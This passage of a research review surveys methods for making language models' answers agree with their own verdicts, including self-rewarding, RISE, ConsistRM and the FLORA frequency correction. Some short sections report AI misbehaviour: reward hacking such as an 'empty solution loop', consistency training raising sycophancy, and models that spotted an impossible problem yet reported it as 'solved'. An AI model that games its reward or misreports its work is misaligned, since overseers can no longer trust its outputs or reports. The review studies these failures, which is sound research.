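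Pres and colleagues recognise that the consistency score φ alone can reward useless behaviour, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. One remedy is to maximise L + λE[φ], where L is an ordinary training objective based on correct answers or other outside feedback, E[φ] is the average of φ and λ sets its weight. This loses the main advantage of the 2023 method, which needed no correct answers. They also concede that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty and may hurt performance on tasks that need flexibility. They cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* as evidence that such training can increase sycophancy.

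The agreement filter may miss a fact even when the model's weights hold it. If the correct answer is missing from 1,000 samples, it will almost never appear in a training set with a few samples per question, so the filter has no correct pair to keep. Training on other questions might still make the answer more likely. Otherwise, someone has to supply the answer as a candidate and have the validator rank it against the model's own answers.

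Rodriguez and colleagues cite the hidden-knowledge results when they argue for training the generator to follow the validator. P(True)'s advantage over the generator's probabilities supports their argument, but the 40% gap does not. The best external score was always P(True), so the gap measures how much the probe outperformed the validator. Training on the validator's verdicts can't directly give the generator the information that only the probe detected. A developer could instead use the probe to choose the training answers, but would first need labelled answers to train it.

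## 2024–2026: Training a model to solve and to check by reinforcement learning

Consistency fine-tuning learns only from outputs that pass its filter. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. In GRPO, a common version, the size of the push depends on how a response compares with the others to the same prompt:

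A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, A is 1.73 for each of those two and −0.58 for each of the others. If all eight earn the same reward, A is 0 for every answer and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by an outside check, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running unit tests on code. The same check can grade the model's verdicts, because the validator should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If training makes the model accurate as both generator and validator, the two roles will agree as a side effect. The first well-known method for training both roles, however, used the model's own verdicts as the reward.

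### The model's own scores as the reward

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Meta's open model Llama 2 70B to answer instructions and to score answers out of 5. They began with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 scoring examples. A model had written the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

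The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, unless they tied. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. They ran this process twice, using the updated model to write and score the second set of responses.

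| | After human data | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs of responses ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became better at following instructions, as judged by GPT-4 and by the researchers in a small blind comparison. But its responses more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer responses tend to get higher ratings. Its scores for maths and facts fell slightly, which doesn't suggest better knowledge. The researchers conclude that the training mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

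The validator also improved, mostly from training on the human-ranked examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds added only 3 points. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge individual steps of a solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly at maths.

Whether such a loop helps depends heavily on how accurate the validator is at the start. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, counting a model's verdict on its own answer as correct if it matched GPT-5's. On a safety task, 84.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts were correct at the start, and three rounds of self-rewarding training raised its share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then repeated the training after flipping some correct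 verdicts at random. With 80.6% of verdicts correct at the start, the share of good answers rose by only 0.3 points. With 72.1% correct, it fell by 13.3 points, and with 17.0% correct, it fell to 11.6%. The turning point was different for a smaller Llama model, so 80% isn't a general threshold.

Most of the damage at 72.1% came from a feedback loop in which bad verdicts made the validator worse, and it then produced more bad verdicts. In a control experiment, a validator that was frozen during training supplied the verdicts. The first update was the same in both versions, but by the third round quality had fallen a further 12.8 points in the self-rewarding version and 0.1 points with the frozen validator. Random flips may understate the problem, since a real validator tends to make the same mistakes as its generator.

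### One wrong answer under two rewards

Under an agreement reward, both roles receive a reward whenever the validator accepts the generator's answer. The table compares this reward with one based on an answer key, using 7 + 8 as the example prompt.

| Answer | Verdict | Agreement reward, each role | Answer key: generator | Answer key: validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15" | True | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "15" | False | 0 | 1 | 0 |
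| "14" | False | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "14" | True | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the model writes the wrong answer "14" and then accepts it, the agreement reward gives both roles full credit, while a reward based on the answer key gives them none. If the model rejects the answer instead, the agreement reward penalizes the validator for catching the mistake.

Over many samples, the two rewards push the validator in opposite directions on wrong answers. Let g be the probability that the generator writes "15", a the probability that the validator accepts "15", and b the probability that it accepts "14". The average rewards are

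- agreement: g·a + (1 − g)·b;
- validator with an answer key: g·a + (1 − g)·(1 − b).

With g = 0.7, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, both rewards average 0.57. If the validator accepts everything, its agreement reward rises to 1, but its answer-key reward rises only to 0.7. To earn 1 from the answer key, it must accept every "15" and reject every "14". Li and colleagues' random requests for wrong answers remove the gain from accepting everything, but the model can still earn full reward by treating "14" as right throughout.

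### Rewarding both roles against an answer key

RISE, a method from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, trains both roles in each update:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each maths problem.
2. A program gives a solution 1 if the final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if it isn't in the required box.
3. A new prompt shows the model one of its solutions along with the scoring rules. The model writes a critique and predicts the score.
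4. The program rewards the prediction if it matches the score from step 2.
5. One update trains the model on both the solutions and the critiques.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 8,523 problems. They compared RISE with the same training without the checking task. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Role | Before training | Solving only | RISE |
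|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 1.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| 1.5B | Checking | 20.2 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| 3B | Solving | 14.1 | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| 3B | Checking | 25.3 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| 7B | Solving | 17.5 | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| 7B | Checking | 50.5 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

Solving-only training made the models much better at maths but left them bad at checking their own solutions. After this training, the 1.5B model solved 2.1% of problems on AIME, a hard competition, and predicted the right score for only 5.0% of its solutions, so it missed almost all of its mistakes. With RISE, it predicted the right score for 85.0%.

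A validator that called every solution wrong could have done better, even though the improvement looks huge. The RISE model solved only 2.9% of the AIME problems, so always answering "wrong" would have scored about 97% if all the wrong answers were in boxes. On the same assumption, it would have averaged 75.6% across the five benchmarks, slightly more than the 1.5B model's 74.5%. The results on MATH500 are more convincing. The 1.5B model solved 54.6% of those problems, so no fixed verdict could have scored above 54.6%, and its validator scored 75.9%. The 7B validator also beat any fixed verdict on MATH500 (83.8% against 74.8%), but on Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, it scored 48.6%, while always answering "wrong" could have scored 65.4%.

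The validator has to practise on the model's current mistakes. When Liu and colleagues instead used solutions from a finished model trained only to solve, the resulting model solved problems about equally well but was much worse at checking its own solutions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also train solving and checking in one process in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*. They had found that separate, general-purpose reward models barely helped a model specialised in reasoning, because its answers differed from those the reward models were trained to judge.

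Better checking slightly helped RISE models choose among their own answers. Weighting a majority vote over four samples by the validator's scores raised accuracy by 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.2 points for the 3B model.

### Training only the validator

In RISE, the extra checking task improves solving by about a point or less. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found a larger role for checking by removing the reward for solving. Their model still wrote solutions, and a program still marked them against reference answers, but training rewarded only the model's verdicts on them. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that always gave the same verdict would have been right only half the time. The researchers also dropped problems on which every solution was wrong.

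The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The solving figures are averages over six maths benchmarks. For the checking figures, the models judged solutions from a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training | Solving (1.5B / 3B / 7B) | Checking (1.5B / 3B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.6 / 59.8 / 64.5 |
| Solving only | 20.2 / 28.5 / 38.9 | 46.0 / 55.2 / 68.8 |
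| Checking only | 21.7 / 29.5 / 38.4 | 62.3 / 65.7 / 69.5 |
| Both in every update | 21.1 / 28.5 / 37.2 | – |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 / 29.4 / 40.3 | – |

Training a model only to check solutions made it about as good at solving problems as training it only to solve them. It also led to shorter solutions, with the 7B model averaging 1,152 tokens per solution, compared with 4,458 after solving-only training. Solving-only training did not reliably improve checking, and it made the 3B model worse at it.

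Chen and colleagues think that a model with better judgement notices errors as it works and wastes less text on empty checks. Their evidence supports this: when they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions, the model trained to check recovered more often than the others. Part of the explanation may be simpler. A model that judges a solution by reworking the problem is rewarded for reworking it correctly, so checking is partly practice at solving.

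Either way, the answer key supplies outside information, which makes these gains easier to interpret than a rise in agreement. They still may not reflect much new knowledge. With majority voting over its own samples, the 1.5B model averaged 23.1% on four benchmarks before any training and 25.1% after checking-only training, so voting already gave the untrained model much of the trained model's ability. The experiments also cover only maths and fairly small models, and some of the differences in the table are a point or less.

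### Shortcuts and costs

A network trained as both generator and validator can still exploit its reward, even with an outside check. *V₁* (2026), which trains a model to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions, describes a possible "empty solution loop". If both solutions in a pair are wrong, the validator is rewarded for giving both low scores. This is easiest when the solutions are blank or obviously wrong, so training may push the generator towards writing such solutions. *V₁* therefore trains the validator only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

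Checking also increases the compute needed for training. For N problems with k solutions each and m verdicts per solution, the model has to write N·k·(1 + m) responses instead of N·k. With 128 problems, eight solutions and one verdict each, that is 2,048 responses instead of 1,024. RISE limits the extra responses by checking only a fraction of its solutions. *FABSVer* (2026) avoids them by having the model write the solution and the verdict in a single response. But the validator then continues from the generator's reasoning, so this is a weaker test of whether the model would accept the same answer in a separate prompt.

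### Consistency signals without an answer key

Many judgements, such as which of two replies is more helpful, have no answer that a program can look up. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) trains only a validator for such cases, using the validator's consistency with itself. The model reads a question and two responses, writes a critique and names the better response.

The main reward depends on agreement over time. For each pair of responses, the model makes eight judgements, scored −1 for response A and +1 for response B. The method averages them, adds the average of its labels for the same pair from earlier rounds, and takes the sign of the sum as the new label:

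label = sign(average of current judgements + average of earlier labels).

A judgement gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the sum is zero, every judgement gets a reward of 0. Suppose A counts as −1 and B as 1. If five of the eight judgements favour A, their average is −0.25, and if three of the four earlier labels were B, their average is 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the label is B, and training rewards the three judgements that favoured B even though they were in the minority.

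A judgement earns a second reward of 0.1 if it matches the label and its critique is among the most similar to the model's other critiques of the same pair. Another model measures the similarity by converting each critique into a list of numbers. A response in the wrong format gets −5.

On five benchmarks of human preferences and other judgements, ConsistRM raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning on human labels reached 72.5%, and using only the majority of the current judgements as the label reached 71.7%. The lead over human labels came from the critique reward, which the human-label run didn't have, as ConsistRM scored 72.2% without that reward.

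The memory of earlier labels seems to matter most for stability. Removing it lowered the average to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model. With the memory in place, the share of labels that matched human preferences rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. ConsistRM also made a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, less sensitive to the order of the responses. Its accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 65.2% when a judgement counted only if it was right in both orders. This is a gain in accuracy as well as consistency, since a validator that was consistently wrong would score zero.

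The evidence on reward hacking is weaker. Liang and colleagues replaced the critique reward with one for confident wording, measured by token probabilities. They tested the model on the same two benchmarks, this time with one order per pair on the first. Average accuracy fell from 68.2% to about 65.4%, and nearly all of the drop came from JudgeBench. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which the model becomes confident in its errors. That is plausible, but the drop could also mean that confidence is a less useful signal.

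ConsistRM also used human labels to choose its training data, though not in the reward. The researchers removed pairs on which all eight judgements matched the human preference. A developer without labels could remove every pair on which the eight judgements agreed, but would then also lose the pairs on which all eight were wrong.

The method is weak on those pairs because a model that always prefers the worse response earns the full reward for each judgement. The memory can also preserve an early mistake. When all earlier labels favour A, even eight judgements for B only bring the sum to zero, which cancels the reward for that round without reversing the label. This may do more good than harm when 80% of the starting labels are correct, but a weaker validator's errors could persist.

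### Tasks that a program can't mark

A mathematical proof is right or wrong, but a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument is valid, and some problems ask only for a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore trains a validator to find faults in proofs and uses its scores to train the generator. A check called meta-verification tests whether the faults the validator reports are real. As the generator's proofs become harder to judge, the method uses more computing power on verification to label new proofs without human annotation, then trains the validator on these labels.

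Repeated checks can remove random errors from those labels, but not an error that the validator makes every time, so the reward remains less reliable than one based on an answer key.

For advice, summaries and other open-ended writing, developers have to rely on human judgement at some point, though the 1,630 scoring examples in the self-rewarding experiment suggest they may not need much of it. A validator that was accurate at the start may not stay accurate, because training changes both the validator and the answers it judges. After each round, a developer could have people label a fresh sample of the model's answers, and freeze the validator or stop training if its judgements begin to diverge from the human labels.

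## 2025–2026: How generation and validation of facts develop during training

A validator can become more or less accurate during training even if nobody trains it to judge answers. Davidson and colleagues taught language models invented facts and tested them as both generators and validators throughout training. The validator learned to recognise a fact before the generator could produce it, and it forgot the fact more slowly. When the researchers later changed the fact, the generator switched to the new answer, but the validator accepted both the new answer and the old one.

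So the role that deserves more trust may depend on how far a model has got in learning a particular fact.

### Three kinds of gap

In this work, a GV-gap means that a model validates more accurately than it generates. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

| Kind of gap | Example | Is there a right answer? | Where the ability comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Naming a capital, or recognising its name | Yes | Particular training sentences |
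| Computational | Filling in a sudoku, or checking one | Yes | Many scattered examples |
| Aesthetic | Writing a fine poem, or recognising one | No objective measure | Probably even more scattered examples |

A model that checks sudokus well may still judge prose poorly, so results on one task are weak evidence about the other. Gaps between generating and validating facts are the easiest to study, because a researcher can control which sentences teach the model a fact.

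### Scoring the two roles

The generator's score, U_G, is the average probability that it gives the right answer. The validator's score depends on how often people propose wrong answers to it. If α is the share of proposals that are wrong,

U_V = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer).

A validator that knows nothing can still score well by always giving the likelier verdict. The corrected score subtracts what that would earn:

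U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α).

Suppose a validator accepts 95% of right proposals and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If 10% of proposals are wrong, its U_V is 0.915, but accepting every proposal would score 0.9, so the corrected score is 0.015. If half the proposals are wrong, the same validator has a U_V of 0.775 and a corrected score of 0.275. Davidson and colleagues report results for the second case, where chance is 50%.

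The paper also defines a version for a model that judges its own answers, in which α is the generator's error rate. This version subtracts the generator's score, U_G, from the validator's score to measure how much better the validator does. It lacks a needed correction, because if a generator is right 20% of the time, a validator that rejects everything scores 80% and appears to be 60 points better.

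### 150 invented facts

Only the companies that build commercial models know how often a given fact appeared in the training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, for a total of 1,500 training sentences.

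The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of eight open models, one small (3 to 4 billion parameters) and one larger (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training data contained only plain statements, with none of the question formats used in the tests. To offset any tendency to say "yes", they asked the models both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

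They also asked control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. Accuracy on these barely changed with training, so the models hadn't simply started to accept any claim about the new drug. But a model can reject the malaria claim using facts about malaria from earlier training. The researchers avoided pairing an invented drug with an unrelated invented disease because they considered such a question to have no definite answer. Without that harder test, an early validator might only be recognising two names from its training and not have learned that they belong together.

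### Learning, forgetting and replacing a fact

In all eight models, validation improved before generation. For a while, a model could validate facts with accuracy well above chance while generating almost none of them. This gap between validation and generation shrank as the models learned the facts in both roles. It shrank faster in the larger models, though the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would miss the gap.

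This order makes sense if a validator needs less information than a generator. Suppose training raises the probability of "Hoibalbali" as an answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The generator will still hardly ever write it, but the increase may be large enough for the validator to distinguish it from a name that training didn't make more likely.

Davidson and colleagues then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while validation declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher accuracy, especially in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed, but it did not indicate how accurate validation remained.

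In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote every training sentence with a new answer. The generator almost stopped giving the old answer, while the validator accepted both, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer had become false. Real-world updates often omit this too, as when a news story names a new minister without mentioning the previous one.

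A validator could reasonably accept both Hoibalbali and its replacement, since a disease can have two cures. Accepting two answers is clearly a contradiction only when a fact has a single possible answer, such as the capital of a country. Reporting those facts separately would show how much of the result is error.

Other experiments suggest that the generator doesn't always switch fully to the new fact. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), Qwen-3-4B still gave the outdated answer to between 0.03% and 9.81% of reworded questions after an update, depending on the updating method and dataset. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model that had learned the false fact that Japan's official language is Swedish. The model recalled this while reasoning,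 but then changed its answer to Japanese because that was true "in reality". The old fact was still in the weights, and a longer answer gave the model more chances to return to it.

The experiments with invented facts also differ from ordinary training because the models learned the facts after their main training, and from short sentences that stated each fact outright. Davidson and colleagues expect messier data to produce larger effects, but they haven't tested this.

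### Real facts in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

To see whether commercial models behave similarly, the researchers used real facts from 2002 to 2024 that the media cover to different extents: S&P 500 closing values, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They created the wrong statements by changing the index by up to 2%, the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers.

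The models could often neither generate nor validate facts about older and less widely covered events. With more coverage, validation improved first, and with still more, the models did well at both. They reached this last stage earliest for the share index and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

The table gives averages over the three datasets, in percent. The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows how accurate the validator would be if it correctly judged every fact the generator knows and guessed on the rest.

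| Model | Generator accuracy | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements rejected | Validator accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 68 |

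Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models, which developers make by distillation, training them to imitate larger ones. But they measure the gap here by subtracting generator accuracy from validator accuracy, without correcting for chance. By that measure, GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap of the six models, although its validator accuracy is below chance. The other five models' validator accuracy is within two points of chance. These averages are therefore no evidence that the models can validate facts they can't generate.

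The averages may hide a real gap in particular periods, though. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 generated 50% of scores correctly, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, with margins of error of five to seven points on each figure. Its average validation accuracy of 84% is nine points above the 75% expected if it guessed whenever it couldn't generate the score. The gap could arise if the model had learned only who won some games, which would let it reject some wrong scores but not produce the right one.

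Asking a model to judge proposed answers can therefore settle some disputes that asking it for the answer can't. If two people propose different scores for one of these games and one of them is right, GPT 5.4 would accept only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time, assuming its two verdicts are independent.

Models can make the same mistakes, which limits how much a second model helps with checking facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong basketball score in 17.2% of cases, 2.3 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap presumably comes from old or obscure games that are hard for any model.

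Verdicts on the hardest questions may also reflect guesses about the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of lottery numbers from 2002 on the grounds that statements in such prompts often match the record. In another reply, it rejected a set on the grounds that the numbers were probably a fabricated test. None of the models declined to give a verdict, though several often declined to generate an answer.

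One experiment tested whether models accept both old and new facts, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Only one song can hold a given rank in a given week, so accepting two is a contradiction. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs from one week before or after. In a regression, the odds of rejection were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that rejected 80% of random songs would then reject about 70% of songs from nearby weeks. The models may still accept facts learned from earlier charts, as in the experiment with invented facts, or they may be imprecise about dates.

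### Whether more reasoning closes the gap

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium, so that a model writes more intermediate text before answering, hardly changed generation but made the OpenAI validators more likely to answer "yes". The share of correct statements that GPT 5.4 mini accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of wrong ones it accepted also rose, from 46% to 57%.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that reasoning makes models much better at recalling facts they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without reasoning, compared with 11–12% with reasoning.

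The two results are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of reasoning. Most of the benefit may come from the first few reasoning steps. The studies also tested different facts, and reasoning cannot recover a lottery number that the model never stored.

The Wikipedia facts are separate evidence that a model can recognise an answer it can't produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. For example, a question in the original order might be where the band Oasis first performed, and the reversed question would be which band first performed at that club. Reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form.

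The scoring exaggerates the difference between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four recall tests. A model with a 95% chance of passing each recall test would pass all four only 81% of the time if its errors were independent.

### Harder questions and newer models

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *UQ* that validation improves faster than generation as models become more capable. They had collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange and wanted to screen models' answers without an answer key. To test validators, they used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark with known answers. From OpenAI's o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy at judging other models' answers rose faster than accuracy at answering. o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but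 judged answers correctly 65% of the time.

This is much less impressive after correcting for the accuracy a validator would get by always giving the more likely verdict. In the paper's main comparison of validators, the published figures imply that only about 13% of the answers were right. A validator that rejected every answer would therefore have been about 87% accurate, while the best validator tested reached 85.4%.

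Validation still improved somewhat. With a simple prompt, raw validation accuracy rose from 24.0% for o3-mini to 58.1% for o3. If right and wrong answers count equally, accuracy rose from about 55% to 67% with that prompt, and only from about 58% to 62% with a more detailed one. Most of the raw gain therefore came from o3 rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. Nie and colleagues also found a noisier trend when they added two more models. These questions often require reasoning as well as facts, so part of any gap is computational.

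Newer models can still perform differently at generation and validation. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that had no solution, along with solvable versions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30.

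Three other recent Claude models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. According to AI raters, all 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but 11 then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". A program that checked only the final status would have counted these replies as missing the flaw. The test used flawed questions rather than proposed answers, but consistency training has the same weakness if it uses only the validator's final verdict.

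### What the agreement filter would keep

Davidson and colleagues didn't test consistency fine-tuning, so its likely effect at each stage is inferred from their results. The figures below are invented, except those from the basketball test.

Early in learning, the validator can reject many wrong answers, but the generator produces few right ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are right, and the validator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It keeps 18 right answers and 196 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the answers it keeps are right.

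Training on those pairs could damage the validator, because a validator that had begun to learn a fact would be trained on the output of a generator that hadn't. If the generator writes a particular wrong name in 30% of requests for a right answer and 10% of requests for a wrong one, the 2023 method triples the validator's odds of accepting that name (30/10). An acceptance rate of 20% would then rise to 43%.

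The filter should work best once the generator is sometimes right. At the basketball rates, 50 of every 100 answers would be right. The validator would accept 40 of those and 6 of the wrong ones, so about 87% of the accepted answers would be right. The actual share would probably be lower, because the researchers wrote the wrong scores themselves, and models are more likely to accept their own mistakes.

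Filtering might also restore a fact that the generator has started to forget, since the validator still recognises it. This would require drawing enough samples that some contain the right answer.

After an update, outdated answers pass the filter along with current ones. If 5% of the generator's answers are outdated and the validator accepts both kinds equally often, 5% of the surviving answers will be outdated. Asking the generator for wrong answers as well as right ones could help. If it gives the old answer to 5% of requests for a right answer and 30% of requests for a wrong one, the validator's odds of accepting that answer fall to a sixth of their previous value. A validator that accepted the old answer 90% of the time would then accept it 60% of the time. Here the generator is more up to date than the validator, so making the validator agree with it would correct an error.

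Davidson and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could check these predictions. They could apply consistency fine-tuning at several points while a model learns, forgets and updates the invented facts, then test the model as both generator and validator against the known answers.

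## July 2026: Correcting for how common an answer is

"Helium" and "oganesson" are both correct answers to "What's an example of a noble gas?", so a good validator should accept both. A good generator will still write "helium" much more often, because people rarely mention oganesson. The generator's probability for an answer depends on both how common the answer is and whether it is correct, while the validator's verdict should depend only on correctness. Training the two to match can therefore remove a difference that isn't an error.

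In 2025, Rodriguez and three colleagues built RankAlign, a training method that assumes the generator's and the validator's log-odds should correlate. Three of the four, including Rodriguez, revised that assumption in July 2026, when they published FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment). FLORA adjusts the generator's score for how common an answer is, then trains the generator to rank answers in the validator's order.

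The same problem arises when one answer has two names, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", and when answers are long. One test prompt asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short email with only a few placeholders got a higher generator score than one that followed the instruction, partly because every extra token lowers the total probability of a text.

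### Earlier corrections

In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues described this problem in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the right option, but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. The researchers divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, "? the answer is:". For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

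Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, compared two prompts instead, one with "Answer:" and one with "Incorrect Answer:". A candidate answer with probability p after the first and p′ after the second gets an initial score proportional to p/(p + p′). They used these scores to choose among candidates and left the model's weights unchanged. FLORA uses a similar comparison, but Rodriguez and colleagues derive it from a theory and train the model on it.

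### What a rational agent would do

The theory describes an imaginary agent whose answers and verdicts both follow from its beliefs. For a given question, a validity vector marks every possible response with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The true vector for the noble gas question has a 1 for each of the seven elements, in every spelling, and a 0 for everything else. The agent may not know which vector is true, so it assigns each one a probability. Three quantities follow for any answer y:

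- p_V, the validator's probability of accepting y, is the total probability of the vectors that mark y as correct.
- p_G is the probability that the agent writes y when the prompt asks for a right answer. The agent draws a vector at random according to its beliefs, then a policy, π, picks one of the answers that the vector marks as correct.
- p_G′ is the probability that it writes y when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. A second policy, π′, then picks one of the answers that the vector marks as incorrect.

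When asked for a right answer, the agent never gives one that it believes to be false. Rodriguez and colleagues take this rule from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality. The policies can still favour common answers over rare ones, and the theory doesn't specify how strongly they should. Some researchers want a model to spread its probability evenly over the right answers, while others want it to match how often each one appears in ordinary text.

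If p_V is neither 0 nor 1, the theorem states that

p_V/(1 − p_V) = (p_G/p_G′) · r,

where r is the average of π′(y) over the vectors that mark y as incorrect, divided by the average of π(y) over those that mark it as correct. Both averages weight the vectors by their probabilities.

The proof has two steps:

1. To write y as a right answer, the agent has to draw a vector that marks y as correct, which happens with probability p_V, and π then has to pick y. So p_G equals p_V times the average of π(y) over those vectors. In the same way, p_G′ equals (1 − p_V) times the average of π′(y) over the vectors that mark y as incorrect.
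2. Dividing the first equation by the second gives p_G/p_G′ = [p_V/(1 − p_V)] · (1/r), and multiplying both sides by r gives the theorem.

An invented example shows what the ratio does. The agent is fairly sure that oganesson is a noble gas and that hydrogen isn't, but hydrogen comes to mind much more easily.

| | Oganesson | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is a noble gas, p_V | 80% | 20% |
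| Chance of picking it as a right answer, if believed right | 2% | 40% |
| p_G | 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6% | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% |
| Chance of picking it as a wrong answer, if believed wrong | 2% | 40% |
| p_G′ | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% |
| p_G/p_G′ | 4 | 0.25 |
| Validator's odds, p_V/(1 − p_V) | 4 | 0.25 |

The agent writes hydrogen five times as often as oganesson, so hydrogen ranks higher by p_G alone. Dividing by p_G′ reverses the order and reproduces the validator's odds exactly.

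### The unknown factor r

The match is exact because r is 1 for both answers in the table. For example, the agent is as likely to give hydrogen as a wrong answer when it believes hydrogen is wrong as it is to give it as a right answer when it believes hydrogen is right. But r can differ from 1, because there are far more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose the agent usually says "banana" when asked for a wrong answer, and says "hydrogen" only 1% of the time when it believes hydrogen is wrong. Then p_G′ for hydrogen falls to 0.8%, and its ratio rises to 10, above oganesson's 4. Because r also falls, to 0.025, the validator's odds for hydrogen are still 0.25, but a score that leaves out r would rank hydrogen first.

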